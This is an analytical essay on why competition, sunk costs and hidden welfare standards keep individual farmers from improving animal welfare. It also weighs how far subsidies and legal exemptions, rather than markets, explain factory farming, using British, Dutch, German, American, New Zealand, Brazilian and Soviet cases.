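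Lower labour costs are another attraction. Goldgaber and Mandalika (2025), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Digital Agriculture*, report that experts see these savings as one of the main reasons for automating farms of all kinds. Some insect farms already need hardly any workers. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe a British system in a shipping container where AI manages the insects' feeding, growth and slaughter.

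Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch base their prediction on farmers' incentives, not on measurements from farms that have installed the technology. Those incentives depend partly on the law. A European broiler farmer who has reached the legal density limit can use better monitoring only to keep his existing birds healthier. The United States has no federal density limit, so a farmer there can also use better monitoring to add birds.

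## Why one producer cannot raise welfare alone

A farmer who treats his animals better than buyers will pay for has to cover the extra cost out of his own profit. In most kinds of livestock farming, his profit is too small to cover it.

### A farm with nine pence to spare

The British farm consultancy ADAS estimated that it costs £1.81 to raise a standard chicken and £2.14 to raise one to the Better Chicken Commitment, the British version of the European Chicken Commitment. The Commitment chicken lives ten days longer. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* reports a similar percentage gap in other countries. Conventional chicken costs from 99 cents per kilogram of live bird in Poland to 107 in Germany, while Commitment chicken costs from 117 to 127.

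Suppose a farmer raises 100,000 standard birds a year and sells them at the going rate of £1.90, making a profit of 9p a bird, or £9,000 a year. If he adopts the Commitment and the slaughterhouse still pays £1.90, he loses 24p a bird, or £24,000 a year. To keep his old profit he would have to charge £2.23, which is 17% more than the slaughterhouse pays other farms. Without adopting the Commitment, he could spend up to 9p a bird on drier litter or more space before making a loss, but spending the full 9p would leave him no profit and no reserve for a bad year.

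### When two farms are trapped

Even if every farmer disliked keeping lame birds, all of them might go on doing it. Suppose two farms with ADAS's costs supply a town, and each farmer would give up 5p a bird to have healthier ones. Buyers can't tell the birds apart, so both farms get the same price. Higher costs reduce supply, so the price rises from £1.90 if both keep standard birds to £2.06 if one farm switches to healthier birds and £2.23 if both do. The table shows what each farmer gains in pence per bird, counting the satisfaction of keeping healthier birds as 5p.

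| | B keeps standard birds | B improves |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps standard birds** | A 9, B 9 | A 25, B −3 |
| **A improves** | A −3, B 25 | A 14, B 14 |

Both farmers would rather improve and get 14p each than keep standard birds and get 9p each. But if B keeps standard birds, A gets 9p by doing the same and loses 3p by improving. If B improves, A gets 25p by keeping standard birds and only 14p by improving. B faces the same choice, so neither improves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both farmers would solve it, but a promise might not, because each farmer gains by breaking it. In a market with hundreds of farms, one farm's choice doesn't affect the price, so a farmer who improves alone loses the full 24p and gains only 5p of satisfaction.

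The dilemma disappears at some other prices. If the town can also buy foreign chicken, the price might rise only to £2.10 when both farms improve. Each farmer would then get 1p, less than the 9p he started with. A binding rule would therefore hurt both farmers, who do better by leaving the chickens in the same conditions as before.

The problem also changes if shops pay less for standard birds once better ones are common. If a farmer who kept standard birds while his neighbour improved got only the old £1.90, he would make 9p, but he could make 14p by improving too. Each farmer would then want to do whatever the other did. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is easier to solve because each farmer only needs to be confident that the other will improve.

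### What holds farms in place

In 1958, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described why farmers' profits tend not to last, a process he called a treadmill. Suppose eggs sell for 80 cents a dozen and cost 75 cents to produce, and a new cage cuts the cost to 67. The first farmers to buy it make 13 cents a dozen. Others follow, output rises, and the price falls to 72 cents, so shoppers end up with most of the gain. A farmer still using the old method now loses 3 cents a dozen and has to buy the cage or leave the business.

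A farmer who refuses the cage because he dislikes it loses the same 3 cents as one who is slow to adopt it. The treadmill also works between countries. British meat processors told a parliamentary committee that breeding had once made Britain's pig production world-class in efficiency, but that much of the world had since caught up. The process spreads practices that cut costs, whether they help animals, as vaccines do, or harm them, as cages do. It also makes any improvement that raises costs hard to keep up.

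Buildings commit farmers to a method for decades. At the prices in Matthews and Sumner's study, a battery house for 200,000 hens costs about $3 million, and an aviary for the same number costs about $7.8 million. The battery house is of little use for anything else. A farmer who switches halfway through a loan has to pay for the aviary while still paying off the cages. He can't recover what he spent on the cages, so he makes more by using them as long as eggs sell for more than feed, labour and other running costs. Switching costs least when the old building needs replacing anyway.

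A contract grower has even less choice. The integrator picks the breed and feed, and sets the density by deciding how many chicks to deliver. The grower controls mostly daily care, such as ventilation, litter and when to kill a sick bird. Integrators commonly pay each grower according to how their costs compare with those of a group of neighbours, a system economists call a tournament.

For example, an integrator might pay 6 cents per pound of chicken to a grower whose chick and feed costs match the group average of 40 cents a pound, and one cent less for every cent his costs exceed the average. A grower with 20,000 six-pound birds decides to kill 200 lame ones just before collection, though they would have survived the trip. The birds have already eaten their feed, so his cost rises to 40.4 cents a pound and his fee falls to 5.6 cents. He earns about $550 less than the $7,200 he would have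 received for the full flock. If every grower in the group had done the same, the average would have risen too, and he would have lost only $72.

Raising welfare alone is also harder because buyers can't see how an animal lived. Economists call meat and eggs **credence goods** in this respect, since buyers can't check the quality even after eating them. If half the boxes of eggs on an unmarked shelf come from better housing, a shopper who would pay 50 cents extra for one of those boxes will pay at most 25 cents extra for a box picked at random. A farmer whose better housing adds 40 cents to the cost of a box can't recover that cost, even though the shopper would have paid it if she could tell which eggs were which. Labels can help if shoppers trust them.

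### Britain bans sow stalls

A law that binds every farm in a country should end the dilemma among those farms. According to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, Britain passed a ban on stalls and tethers for sows in 1991 and gave farmers until 1999 to change. Most other EU members allowed stalls until 2013.

The British herd then fell by 38% in five years, from 8.1 million pigs in June 1998 to 5.0 million in June 2003, according to ministerial figures in Hansard (2003). The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009) reports that pig-meat output dropped by 36% between 1998 and 2007. In 1998 Britain produced 84% of the pig meat it ate, and a decade later it imported more than half. The committee called the early ban "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business".

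The UK pig industry had other problems in the same years. World pig prices slumped in 1998, swine fever broke out in 2000, and foot-and-mouth disease followed in 2001. A wasting disease also spread, perhaps because movement restrictions had left farms overcrowded. People in the industry later described the combination to Pig World, a trade magazine, as a "perfect storm". Strak (2002), in *What Has Happened to the UK Pig Sector*, reports that output fell by 12% in 2000 and 15% in 2001, and considers disease a major cause.

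Britain had about 780,000 breeding sows in 1999 and about 470,000 by 2008. The Pig Site's *The future of the UK pig industry?* implies that there were roughly 610,000 in June 2000, shortly before swine fever arrived. More than half of the fall therefore came before the epidemics, when the most likely causes were the ban, the price slump and the strong pound.

A stronger British pound made foreign pork cheaper in British shops even if nothing changed on the farms. Lara, Kelly and Lynch, in *The International Cost Competitiveness of the Irish Pig Industry*, compared production costs in Ireland, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands. Measured in Irish pounds, costs per kilogram rose in Britain between 1995 and 1999 and fell in the other three countries. They attribute the British rise largely to the exchange rate.

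Three groups with an interest in the answer disagreed about how much the ban itself added to running costs. The British Pig Executive, an industry body, told the committee that higher welfare standards added 6.4p per kilogram. Compassion in World Farming put the figure for group housing at 2p, and the RSPCA argued that there was no extra cost once farmers had paid for the conversion. In 2006 a kilogram of pig meat cost 108p to produce in Britain and 91p in Denmark. Even the industry's figure accounts for less than two-fifths of that 17p gap. Danish farmers also weaned 25.9 piglets per sow a year, compared with 21.4 in Britain. Loose housing may explain a little of that difference, but Sweden had stricter rules than Britain and lower costs.

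Conversion was probably the heavier burden. At the accepted estimate of £400 to £700 per sow, a farm with 500 sows needed £200,000 to £350,000, just as prices had collapsed. The government had expected a total cost of £9 million, partly because farmers would have replaced many stalls over the eight years anyway. That figure looks far too low, since converting a tenth of the herd at £400 a sow would have cost £31 million. A trade magazine's estimate of £323 million is probably too high, because it would cover the whole herd at that price, and some farms had never used stalls. The ban seems to have worsened the slump but not to have been its main cause, though nobody has measured how much the ban contributed.

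The ban also achieved less for sows than it seemed to. *Standards fears over pork imports*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, reports the MPs' finding that up to 66% of imported pig meat could have come from farms using methods that were illegal in Britain. If foreign sows replaced the 310,000 that British farmers gave up, as many as 200,000 of the replacements may have been in stalls. The ban stopped British farmers from undercutting each other with lower welfare, but the EU's open market let foreign farmers undercut them all, just as competitors can undercut a single farm that improves alone. Some British retailers partly closed the gap by requiring their Danish suppliers to meet British standards. Danish sources put the extra cost to those farms at 5p to 6p per kilogram.

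### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors tried to solve the problem together. They agreed that by 2020 every supermarket chain would sell fresh chicken only from birds raised to a new standard, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The table compares this standard with ordinary chicken and with one star of the Better Life label, which is run by a Dutch animal protection society. It is based on *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018).

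| | Ordinary | Chicken of Tomorrow | Better Life, one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds per m² | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| Growth per day | 66 g | 50 g | 42 g |
| Age at slaughter | 37–42 days | 49 days | 56 days |
| Covered outdoor area | no | no | yes |

In *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* (2015), the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, objected to the plan to take ordinary chicken off supermarket shelves. Supermarkets sold 95% of the country's chicken, so shoppers would have had almost nowhere else to buy the cheaper kind. EU law lets competitors restrict competition only if, among other things, consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The ACM therefore asked about 1,600 people to choose between chickens that differed in price and in how farmers had raised them. It estimated that shoppers would pay an extra 82 cents per kilogram, 68 cents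 for the welfare improvements and 14 cents for the environmental ones. The extra cost was €1.46 per kilogram, so shoppers would be 64 cents worse off.

The authority's estimates are open to doubt. The same survey implied that people would pay €11.99 more per kilogram for one-star chicken, which is hard to believe of shoppers who mostly bought the cheapest kind. If the survey was that wrong about one product, it is weak evidence about the other. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability?* also notes that the ACM assumed producers would pass on all their extra costs. The chickens' own gain counted only as far as shoppers would pay for it, so a large improvement that few people noticed would have failed the test.

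The ACM also doubted that any supermarket would suffer by moving first, because the chains already sold some better chicken. The Kluwer post argues convincingly that customers who buy organic chicken care less about price, so their loyalty is little evidence of what would happen to a chain that replaced its cheapest chicken.

In *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022) reanalysed the ACM's data from a survey that had told people whether many or few other shoppers chose each product. People valued the lower-welfare chicken more when many others chose it. In a hypothetical example, shoppers would pay €1 extra for the better product when nobody bought it, €1.50 once a quarter of the market did and €2 once half did. If the better product cost €1.80 extra, no firm with a quarter of the market would introduce it alone, but two could introduce it together. A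 survey taken while most people still bought ordinary chicken would miss this social effect. To reverse the ACM's conclusion, though, the effect would have had to be worth 64 cents per kilogram.

The supermarkets changed anyway, and by July 2017 every Dutch chain had its own brand based on the Chicken of Tomorrow. At the largest, Albert Heijn, that brand made up 76% of chicken sales and one-star chicken another 20%. By 2020, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, nearly all supermarket chicken came from birds raised to a higher standard than the original plan set. The ACM took this as evidence that competition could raise standards without an agreement.

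The Dutch supermarket chains do seem to have faced something closer to a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma, since they raised their standards without a binding agreement. But as Bos and colleagues point out, the failed agreement had already given them a shared standard to aim at, and a campaign group, Wakker Dier, had been publicly shaming those that sold the cheapest chicken. It also helped that a few large chains controlled almost the whole market, so each could watch what the others did. Thousands of farmers selling to any slaughterhouse in Europe could not have done the same. The change covered only chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets, so farmers could still raise ordinary birds for other buyers.

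### Germany pays the farmers

In Germany, retailers have paid for improvements directly. The food, meat and farming industries founded Initiative Tierwohl ("animal welfare initiative") in 2015, and most of the money came from the four largest food retailers, Edeka, Rewe, Aldi and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. Farms that join must go beyond the legal minimum, and the scheme covers space, daylight, drinking water and shed climate, among other things (EU CAP Network 2023). Inspectors visit regularly. By the scheme's own account, its retailers had put in €645 million by the end of 2020. Since 2021, slaughterhouses have paid the farmers a premium, which retailers fund by paying more for the meat.

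A farmer in the scheme gets a premium for what he does himself, whether or not his neighbours join, so he no longer has to wait for them. The retailers share the cost, so none of the four is at much of a disadvantage against the others. According to the trade report *Initiative Tierwohl is positioning itself for the future*, the scheme accounts for 90% of participating retailers' trade in poultry and over 50% in pigs.

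The premiums pay for only modest improvements. *Achieving sustainability in a competitive environment*, by the German competition authority (Bundeskartellamt), lists them as €5.28 per pig and 2.75 to 4 cents per kilogram of poultry. Raising a chicken in Germany to the European Chicken Commitment standard costs about 20 cents more per kilogram of live weight, at least five times the poultry premium.

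German officials were more willing than the Dutch to let competitors cooperate, but they attached conditions. At first shoppers could not tell which pork came from farms in the scheme, and the Bundeskartellamt (2017) asked for a way to identify it. It later pressed for more competition over the payments. According to the Bundeskartellamt (2023), a recommended amount was to replace the fixed premium after 2023. Slaughterhouses can bargain below a recommendation, so the change may weaken the assurance that made joining safe for farmers. But the authority's concern was reasonable, since companies could use a joint surcharge simply to raise prices. It objected to a proposed milk surcharge that brought no gain in sustainability.

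### Farms and companies with room to move

Some farmers do raise welfare on their own. About 40% of British sows live outdoors, according to Pig Progress' *United Kingdom*. Huts and fences cost less than a building, and some supermarkets pay extra for outdoor-reared pork. In the chicken example, a farmer with a buyer who would pay 33p more per bird could raise welfare immediately. The number of such buyers limits how many farmers can do the same.

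A producer who raises welfare may also lose his price premium if other producers adopt the same practices. Lusk and Norwood note that cage-free and organic eggs often sold for twice the price of ordinary eggs in the United States. They expected California's ban on battery cages to make cage-free eggs standard and cut the profits of the farmers who had switched first. Farmers who expect to lose a premium have less reason to invest in earning it.

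Large integrators have more freedom than their growers. An integrator can change the breed and density on hundreds of farms at once, and it can change its pay formula so that growers don't lose money by killing a suffering bird. In the British survey of broilers, one of the five companies had far fewer lame birds than the others, so firms in the same market can get different results. But even a company with no rivals would choose a cheaper shed over one that was better for the birds if its customers paid the same for chicken from either, unless its owners were willing to earn less.

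Other improvements pay for themselves, as straw bedding for dairy cows can. Competition helps these spread, because a farmer who adopts them alone makes money and his rivals copy him. They can still spread slowly if they require a new building. If the RSPCA is right that group housing costs no more to run than stalls, a farmer replacing a worn-out sow house would lose little by choosing group housing, but one with ten years left on his loan would still have to spend several hundred pounds per sow to switch.

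## Market outcome or product of subsidies and legal exemptions

Competition can push a farmer into keeping animals badly only if doing so is cheap and legal, and governments influence both. They subsidize feed crops and decide what counts as cruelty and who pays for water pollution. Factory farming might result from competition for cheap food alone, or governments might have made it profitable.

### The case for each explanation

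The case that markets produced factory farming starts with the order in which American farming industrialised. For decades Congress supported the prices of wheat, cotton, maize and milk, but it never ran a lasting price-support programme for broilers. Yet chicken was the first meat to come mostly from large closed sheds. Feed dealers and integrators built the industry on credit because they could sell chicken for less than farmers with farmyard flocks could. Dairy farmers had far more support and kept small herds for much longer. If subsidies had created factory farming, dairy should have industrialised before chicken.

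Those who hold governments responsible for industrial animal farming argue that it looks cheap because other people pay part of its costs. Feed makes up most of the cost of a chicken, and taxpayers support the farmers who grow the feed. Public universities did much of the research on breeding and nutrition. The US Small Business Administration guaranteed about $1.8 billion in loans to poultry growers between 2012 and 2016, according to its inspector general. The Department of Agriculture has paid farmers over $1 billion since 2022 for birds killed to stop bird flu, and these payments lower the financial risk of keeping a hundred thousand hens in one building. State legislatures have exempted ordinary farm practices from cruelty laws and shielded farms from their neighbours' lawsuits.

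Both accounts get their facts right. They disagree about what would happen without the help, and the answer can be roughly estimated for subsidies.

### Cheap American feed

Starmer and Wise (2007), in *Feeding at the Trough*, made the best-known estimate of what American farm policy was worth to factory farms. They found that from 1997 to 2005, maize sold for 23% less than it cost to grow and soybeans for 15% less, which benefited the buyers of the crops. Subsidies covered part of the growers' losses, and farm families covered most of the rest with income from other jobs.

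For broiler companies, feed was about 21% cheaper than it would have been at full cost. Feed was 60% of their costs, so their total costs were about 13% lower. Starmer and Wise put the saving at $1.25 billion a year, or roughly 15 cents a bird. Industrial farms of all kinds saved about $3.9 billion a year.

If that discount disappeared, raising a chicken would cost about 15% more (1 ÷ 0.87). Shop prices would rise by less. If the farm's share of the shop price is between a quarter and a half, a chicken that sells for $8 would cost 30 to 60 cents (about 4% to 7.5%) more.

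Even that probably overstates the effect of subsidies. Estimates of a crop's full cost usually include rent for land the farmer owns and wages for his own work. Rent rises and falls with crop prices and subsidies, so part of that cost would shrink if the subsidies ended. The discount also arose partly because the government interfered less. Until 1996 the US government paid farmers to leave land idle and held grain in reserve, which kept crop prices up. The farm law of that year ended most of these controls, and by Starmer and Wise's figures maize output then rose by 28% and its price fell by 32%.

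If ending crop subsidies raised feed prices by only 5%, a chicken would cost 3% more to raise and about 1% more in the shop. A reasonable range for the rise in US retail prices is therefore 1% to 7.5%. If shoppers buy 0.7% less chicken for every 1% rise in price, a 7.5% rise would reduce purchases by about 5%, or over 400 million broilers a year. Few policies aimed at animals would spare as many, but the remaining 95% of broilers would live as they do now.

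The feed discount also did little to favour cages over other housing. Starmer and Wise put egg farms' saving on feed at 22%, so paying full cost would raise their feed bills by 28%. The table applies that increase to the costs of the commercial egg farm that Matthews and Sumner studied, but only as an illustration, because Matthews and Sumner's data come from later years.

| Cents per dozen eggs | Battery cage | Aviary | Difference |
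|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in the study | 67.0 | 91.3 | 24.3 |
| Extra for feed at full cost | 12.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| New total | 79.0 | 103.6 | 24.6 |

Hens in aviaries eat slightly more than caged hens, so higher feed prices slightly increase the cage's cost advantage in cents. Cheap feed encourages farmers to keep more hens, but the cage's advantage comes mainly from savings on buildings, labour and young hens.

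Pig farming is a better case for the critics. A company that buys all its feed gets the full discount, while a farmer who grows his own maize bears the full cost of growing it. Starmer and Wise estimate that the discount cut large pig farms' operating costs by 15%. Without it, farms with 500 to 2,000 pigs that grew most of their own feed would have had costs per pig similar to those of the large farms. If the large farms had also paid to deal with their surplus manure, the mid-sized farms would have had lower costs.

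The comparison leaves out that the smaller farmer could have bought the same cheap maize, so his loss came from growing maize rather than from keeping fewer pigs. A farm with 1,500 pigs can also use gestation crates. Cheap feed may well have sped up the growth of the largest pig companies without explaining how they housed their sows.

Rising feed prices soon provided a rough test of the theory. By late 2007 demand for ethanol had pushed up the price of maize, and Starmer and Wise noted that livestock companies were paying the full cost of feed for the first time in a decade. They left open whether this would bring back smaller, mixed farms. Maize stayed expensive for most of the next six years, and few smaller farms returned. But the large sheds already existed when maize prices rose, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether anyone would have built them without cheap feed.

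### What European payments buy

European farm payments look like stronger evidence that subsidies shape the industry. Kortleve and colleagues (2024), in *Over 80% of the EU's farming subsidies support emissions-intensive animal products*, traced payments to feed crops as well as to animals. They found that 82% of the money went to animal products, 38% directly and 44% through feed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2024). The figures are for 2013, the latest year with suitable records. The EU's farm budget was €57 billion that year, according to Leiden University's *How EU farm subsidies favour high-emission animal products* (2024).

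However, the share of subsidies that goes to animal products doesn't measure how much subsidies affect their prices. The EU pays most of this money per hectare, and animals and their feed take up most of its farmland, so most of the money would go to animal products even if officials had no wish to favour them. A cattle farmer with 100 hectares of grass gets far more than a chicken farmer whose shed stands on one hectare. The 82% therefore includes a lot of money for grazing animals, and it also includes money for exported food. AFP's *82% of EU farm subsidies bolster high emissions foods* (2024) reports that 12% of the subsidies supported products exported from the EU, including pig meat and cheese.

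A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much subsidies to grain farmers lower the price of chicken. Suppose a farmer receives €250 a hectare, close to the EU average, and harvests six tonnes of wheat from each hectare. The payment is worth about €42 a tonne. A broiler eats around 1.7 kg of feed for each kilogram it gains, so if its feed were all wheat and the price rose by the full €42 without the payment, each kilogram of live chicken would cost 7 cents more. That is about 7% of the cost of an ordinary European broiler, and perhaps 2% to 3.5% of the shop price. The true figure is likely to be much smaller, since farmers get the payment whether or not they grow wheat, and much of the protein in chicken feed comes from imported soya.

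### Support that makes food dearer

OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts total farm support across 56 countries at more than $950 billion in 2025, almost 15% more than in 2023. A large part of this money makes meat more expensive, although campaigners often cite such totals as the reason meat is cheap.

The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) explains that the largest form of support for farmers is market price support, which comes from tariffs, import quotas and minimum prices. A country that taxes imported chicken lets its own farmers charge more. Shoppers rather than taxpayers cover the difference, which the OECD counts as support. Market price support came to $334 billion a year in 2022–24. A tariff on maize helps maize growers but raises feed costs for chicken farmers, so the OECD subtracts the extra cost from chicken farmers'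 support.

Some governments hold food prices down instead. Argentina taxes exports, which keeps more of a crop at home and lowers its price there. An export tax on maize or soya works as a feed subsidy for local chicken companies that buy those crops. But across all the countries the OECD covers, policies that raise prices outweigh those that lower them. WAM's *OECD* (2026), a news agency's summary of the latest figures, puts the net cost to consumers at $204 billion a year in 2023–25, or 4.4% of their spending measured at farm prices.

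Abolishing every farm policy at once would therefore make food slightly cheaper on average, and it could well make chicken cheaper in Europe. The EU charges a tariff of about a euro per kilogram on some frozen boneless chicken imported outside its quotas, many times the 7 cents that crop payments might save on a live bird. Without the tariff, Europeans would probably eat more chicken, and more of it would come from Brazil.

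The amount of support is also a poor guide to how animals live. The table shows support as a share of farm receipts. The figures for the UK and the EU come from FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026), Brazil's from IICA's *Agricultural gross income* (2024), New Zealand's from the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021* (2021), and the range for Switzerland and South Korea from the OECD's *Developments in agricultural policies and support by country* (2025).

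| Country | Support, % of farm receipts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.7 | 2018–20 |
| Brazil | 3.3 | 2021–23 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 2023–25 |
| European Union | 17.4 | 2023–25 |
| Switzerland, South Korea | 40–49 | 2022–24 |

Switzerland and South Korea both rank near the top in farm subsidies, but their welfare rules differ. Switzerland caps the size of poultry and pig farms and gave up battery cages in the early 1990s, while most South Korean hens still live in cages. Switzerland also pays farmers extra for each animal kept in housing that lets it move freely. Governments can use subsidies to pay for more space or for more animals, and most governments attach no welfare conditions to them.

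### What American law leaves out

In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act of 1966 covers animals in laboratories, zoos and the pet trade, but its definition of "animal" excludes farm animals raised for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before cutting them. The Department of Agriculture interprets "livestock" as excluding birds, so the Act does not protect chickens or turkeys, which make up more than 90% of the land animals Americans kill for food. No federal law requires farmers to house animals in ways that protect their welfare.

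All fifty states have laws against cruelty, and many of these would seem to forbid keeping a sow where she cannot turn round. But most states exempt farm practices that are "customary", "normal" or "accepted". In those states, a prosecutor has to show that a farmer did something other farmers don't do, rather than that an animal suffered needlessly.

The exemption makes competition more harmful because it in effect lets the farmers with the lowest costs set the legal standard. When one farmer adopts a new crate that cuts costs, it is unusual at first, and a court might find it cruel. But his rivals have to copy him or lose business, and once most of them have done so, the crate is customary and therefore legal.

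New Jersey's legislature told the state's agriculture department to write humane standards, and the department approved any practice commonly taught at agricultural colleges and veterinary schools. The state's supreme court struck down that rule in 2008 because a practice can be commonly taught without being humane, but it left in place the department's rules allowing gestation crates.

Other laws protect farms from neighbours and from publicity. Every state has a "right-to-farm" law, which limits lawsuits over smells, flies and noise, often once a farm has been running for a year. In 2018 and 2019, juries in North Carolina awarded neighbours of pig farms over $500 million against a subsidiary of Smithfield, the country's largest pork company, before a state cap cut the total to less than $100 million. While the cases were under way, the legislature made such suits harder to bring.

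"Ag-gag" laws make it a crime to film secretly on a farm or to get a job there under false pretences. Federal courts have struck down several, wholly or in part, because they restrict free speech. Where these laws remain in force, shoppers are even less likely to learn how an animal lived, and farmers with better housing find it harder to prove that their competitors' housing is worse.

### Whether an exemption is an intervention

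Someone who blames governments for industrial farming can reasonably call these exemptions favours. A man who kept a dog for months in a crate too narrow to turn round in could be prosecuted, while a pig farmer who does the same to a sow is exempt because the practice is customary. If the starting point is a general rule against cruelty, the exemption is a privilege worth a lot of money to the farmer.

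The answer changes if the starting point is a market with no cruelty law. If a state repealed both its cruelty law and the exemption for farms, dogs would lose protection, but nothing would change for sows. The exemption removes a legal limit on competition without giving farmers money or forcing anyone to use crates. Its existence is therefore not evidence that competition without a cruelty law would have led to a different result.

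The order of events supports this reading. By the 1960s, most eggs sold in American shops came from caged hens. Right-to-farm laws spread from the late 1970s, and many states added farming exemptions to their cruelty laws only in the 1980s and 1990s, so these laws protected an industry that already existed. Even before the exemptions, prosecutors had seldom charged farmers over standard practices, so the cruelty laws had not held the industry back much.

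Right-to-farm laws are more clearly an intervention. They take away neighbours' long-standing right to sue a farm that makes their homes unpleasant, so even someone who wants the state only to protect property should object to them. Ag-gag laws are also interventions, since they punish people for gathering information.

Every farm operates under law. If a visitor takes a hen from a battery cage to a sanctuary, the police treat it as theft. A "free market" in eggs therefore already includes state enforcement of the owner's right to get the hen back. Anyone who calls this market natural and a cruelty law an interference has chosen to take property law for granted.

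### Pollution that nobody pays for

Even without a subsidy, a farm that doesn't pay for the damage it does has lower costs than one that must. US water law requires large farms to limit what they discharge, but it exempts manure that rain washes off fields if the farmer spread the manure according to an approved plan. In 2018 Congress also exempted farms from having to report gases from manure under the country's main toxic-waste law.

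Compassion in World Farming's *Factory farming who benefits* (2023) argues that factory-farmed food only seems cheap, because other people or later generations bear costs that its price leaves out. Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *The Hidden Harms of Factory Farms* (2024) tries to measure these costs for British pigs and chickens, and Faunalytics' *Factory Farms Cost U.K. Taxpayers £1.2 Billion Annually* gives that report's total. Britain produces roughly 3 million tonnes of pig and poultry meat a year, so £1.2 billion is about 40p per kilogram.

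Forty pence is a large sum for chicken, but the estimate comes from a campaign group and should be treated as rough. Its hidden costs include lost farming jobs. Economists wouldn't normally add those to the cost of pollution, because producing the same food with fewer workers is also a saving.

Charging farmers for pollution would not necessarily get animals out of sheds. A slower-growing chicken eats more before slaughter, so it needs more land and produces more manure per kilogram of meat. If the charge reflected that, farmers would pay more for these better-kept birds than for ordinary ones. A charge on greenhouse gases would fall hardest on beef and push shoppers towards chicken, which would mean farming far more animals. Denmark has introduced a tax on farm emissions, including those from livestock. The tax may do a lot for the climate without helping hens. Charges for ammonia or antibiotic-resistant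 diseases would be more likely to penalize crowded sheds.

### New Zealand after subsidies

New Zealand is the closest example of what farmers do when a government stops paying them. In the 1970s the government guaranteed minimum prices, subsidised inputs and offered cheap loans. In 1984, facing an economic crisis, it began to remove almost all of this help. *New Zealand agricultural policy* (2022), published by the British farming body AHDB, reports that profits fell sharply but only about 5% of farmers left the land.

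The reform did not bring a general return to smaller or gentler farming. Between 1990 and 2017, the number of dairy cows rose by 60%, the sheep flock fell by 53%, and farmers came to use over seven times as much nitrogen fertiliser. Most cows still graze outdoors because New Zealand's mild, wet climate makes grass cheaper than bought feed. Chickens can't live on grass, and farmers kept them much as farmers elsewhere did. Most laying hens were still in battery cages nearly thirty years after the reform, when the government decided to phase the cages out. Nearly all meat chickens live in sheds.

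The test is weaker for chicken, because that is New Zealand's least open market. According to the OECD, the country has no import standard for table eggs or uncooked chicken, so nobody can import them, and their prices are above the world level. But the import ban should have made good housing easier to afford. Unlike British pig farmers, New Zealand's chicken farmers had no foreign rivals to undercut them, yet competition with one another was enough to make them choose cages and sheds.

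If "market" means farming with almost no subsidies, New Zealand supports the claim that markets produce factory farming, at least for chickens. It also shows that the outcome depends on costs, because farmers in a market keep animals outdoors where that is cheaper.

### Brazil and the world market

Brazil's chicken farmers, unlike New Zealand's, face foreign competition. Brazil is the third-largest producer of chicken and the largest exporter, according to *Poultry and Products Annual* (Aquino, 2025), a US government report. Its integrators use the same fast-growing breeds and contract system as American ones. The OECD finds almost no market price support there, and total support has fallen from 7.6% of farm income in 2000–02 to 3.3%. Brazil's chicken exports grew several-fold as support fell, whereas an industry that depended on state help should have shrunk.

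The Brazilian state has still done a good deal for chicken companies. OECD (2005) found that Brazil's support was far below that of most rich countries, but a large and growing share came as cheap credit. Cheap loans matter most to farmers who must put up an expensive building before they can sell anything. Embrapa, a public research institute, also developed soybeans that grow in the country's tropical savannah, which gave Brazil some of the world's cheapest feed.

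Brazil therefore supports a weaker claim than New Zealand does. Brazilian sellers compete hard for foreign buyers with little protection, but the state has intervened in their market.

### Factory farms without markets

The Soviet Union built factory farms even though its farmers could not compete on price and private firms could not own the farms. In 1964 the government set up a national poultry organisation, which ran battery-cage egg factories with hundreds of thousands of hens. In the 1970s planners added pig complexes based on Italian designs, and the largest complexes produced 108,000 pigs a year. East Germany had a chain of broiler plants and a pig complex near Eberswalde that held around 200,000 animals. By the mid-1980s East Germany was producing more pork per person than West Germany.

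Soviet leaders wanted cheap meat for political reasons. In 1962 the government raised the prices of meat and butter, and workers in Novocherkassk went on strike. Soldiers killed more than twenty of them. The state then held meat prices almost unchanged for nearly three decades and covered the growing losses. Planners set targets for tonnes of meat and numbers of eggs, and a pig's comfort mattered only if it helped to meet them, much as it does for a pork company.

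The planned economies had some contact with markets. They copied methods that Western companies had developed under competition, bought Western equipment and breeding stock, and imported American grain for feed. East Germany sold pork to the West to earn foreign currency. Perhaps the planned economies would not have invented the battery cage on their own. But nobody forced them to adopt it, and a government that owned every large farm could have given hens more room without fearing that competitors would undercut it.

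Russia after 1991 provides some of the best evidence that subsidies matter. The government freed food prices and cut support for farms, and the number of pigs fell from about 38 million in 1990 to about 16 million in 2000. Incomes collapsed in the same years, so lost subsidies explain only part of the fall. The industry later recovered under private companies, with subsidised loans and limits on imports, and these companies again built large closed sheds.

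The Soviet case shows that factory farms can also arise outside market economies. Producers have the same reason to confine animals under any system that rewards cheap meat and eggs and gives the animals no means to resist. Markets are the most common such system today.

### How much each cause explains

Competition for cheap food is enough to produce factory farming without subsidies if the technology exists, the law treats animals as property, and no effective rule limits how farmers keep them. The evidence from New Zealand and Brazil makes this likely but not certain, because neither country's market was entirely free of state help. In most rich countries, subsidies probably change the shop price of chicken by a few percent at most. They affect the number of animals and the size of farms more than whether hens are kept in cages.

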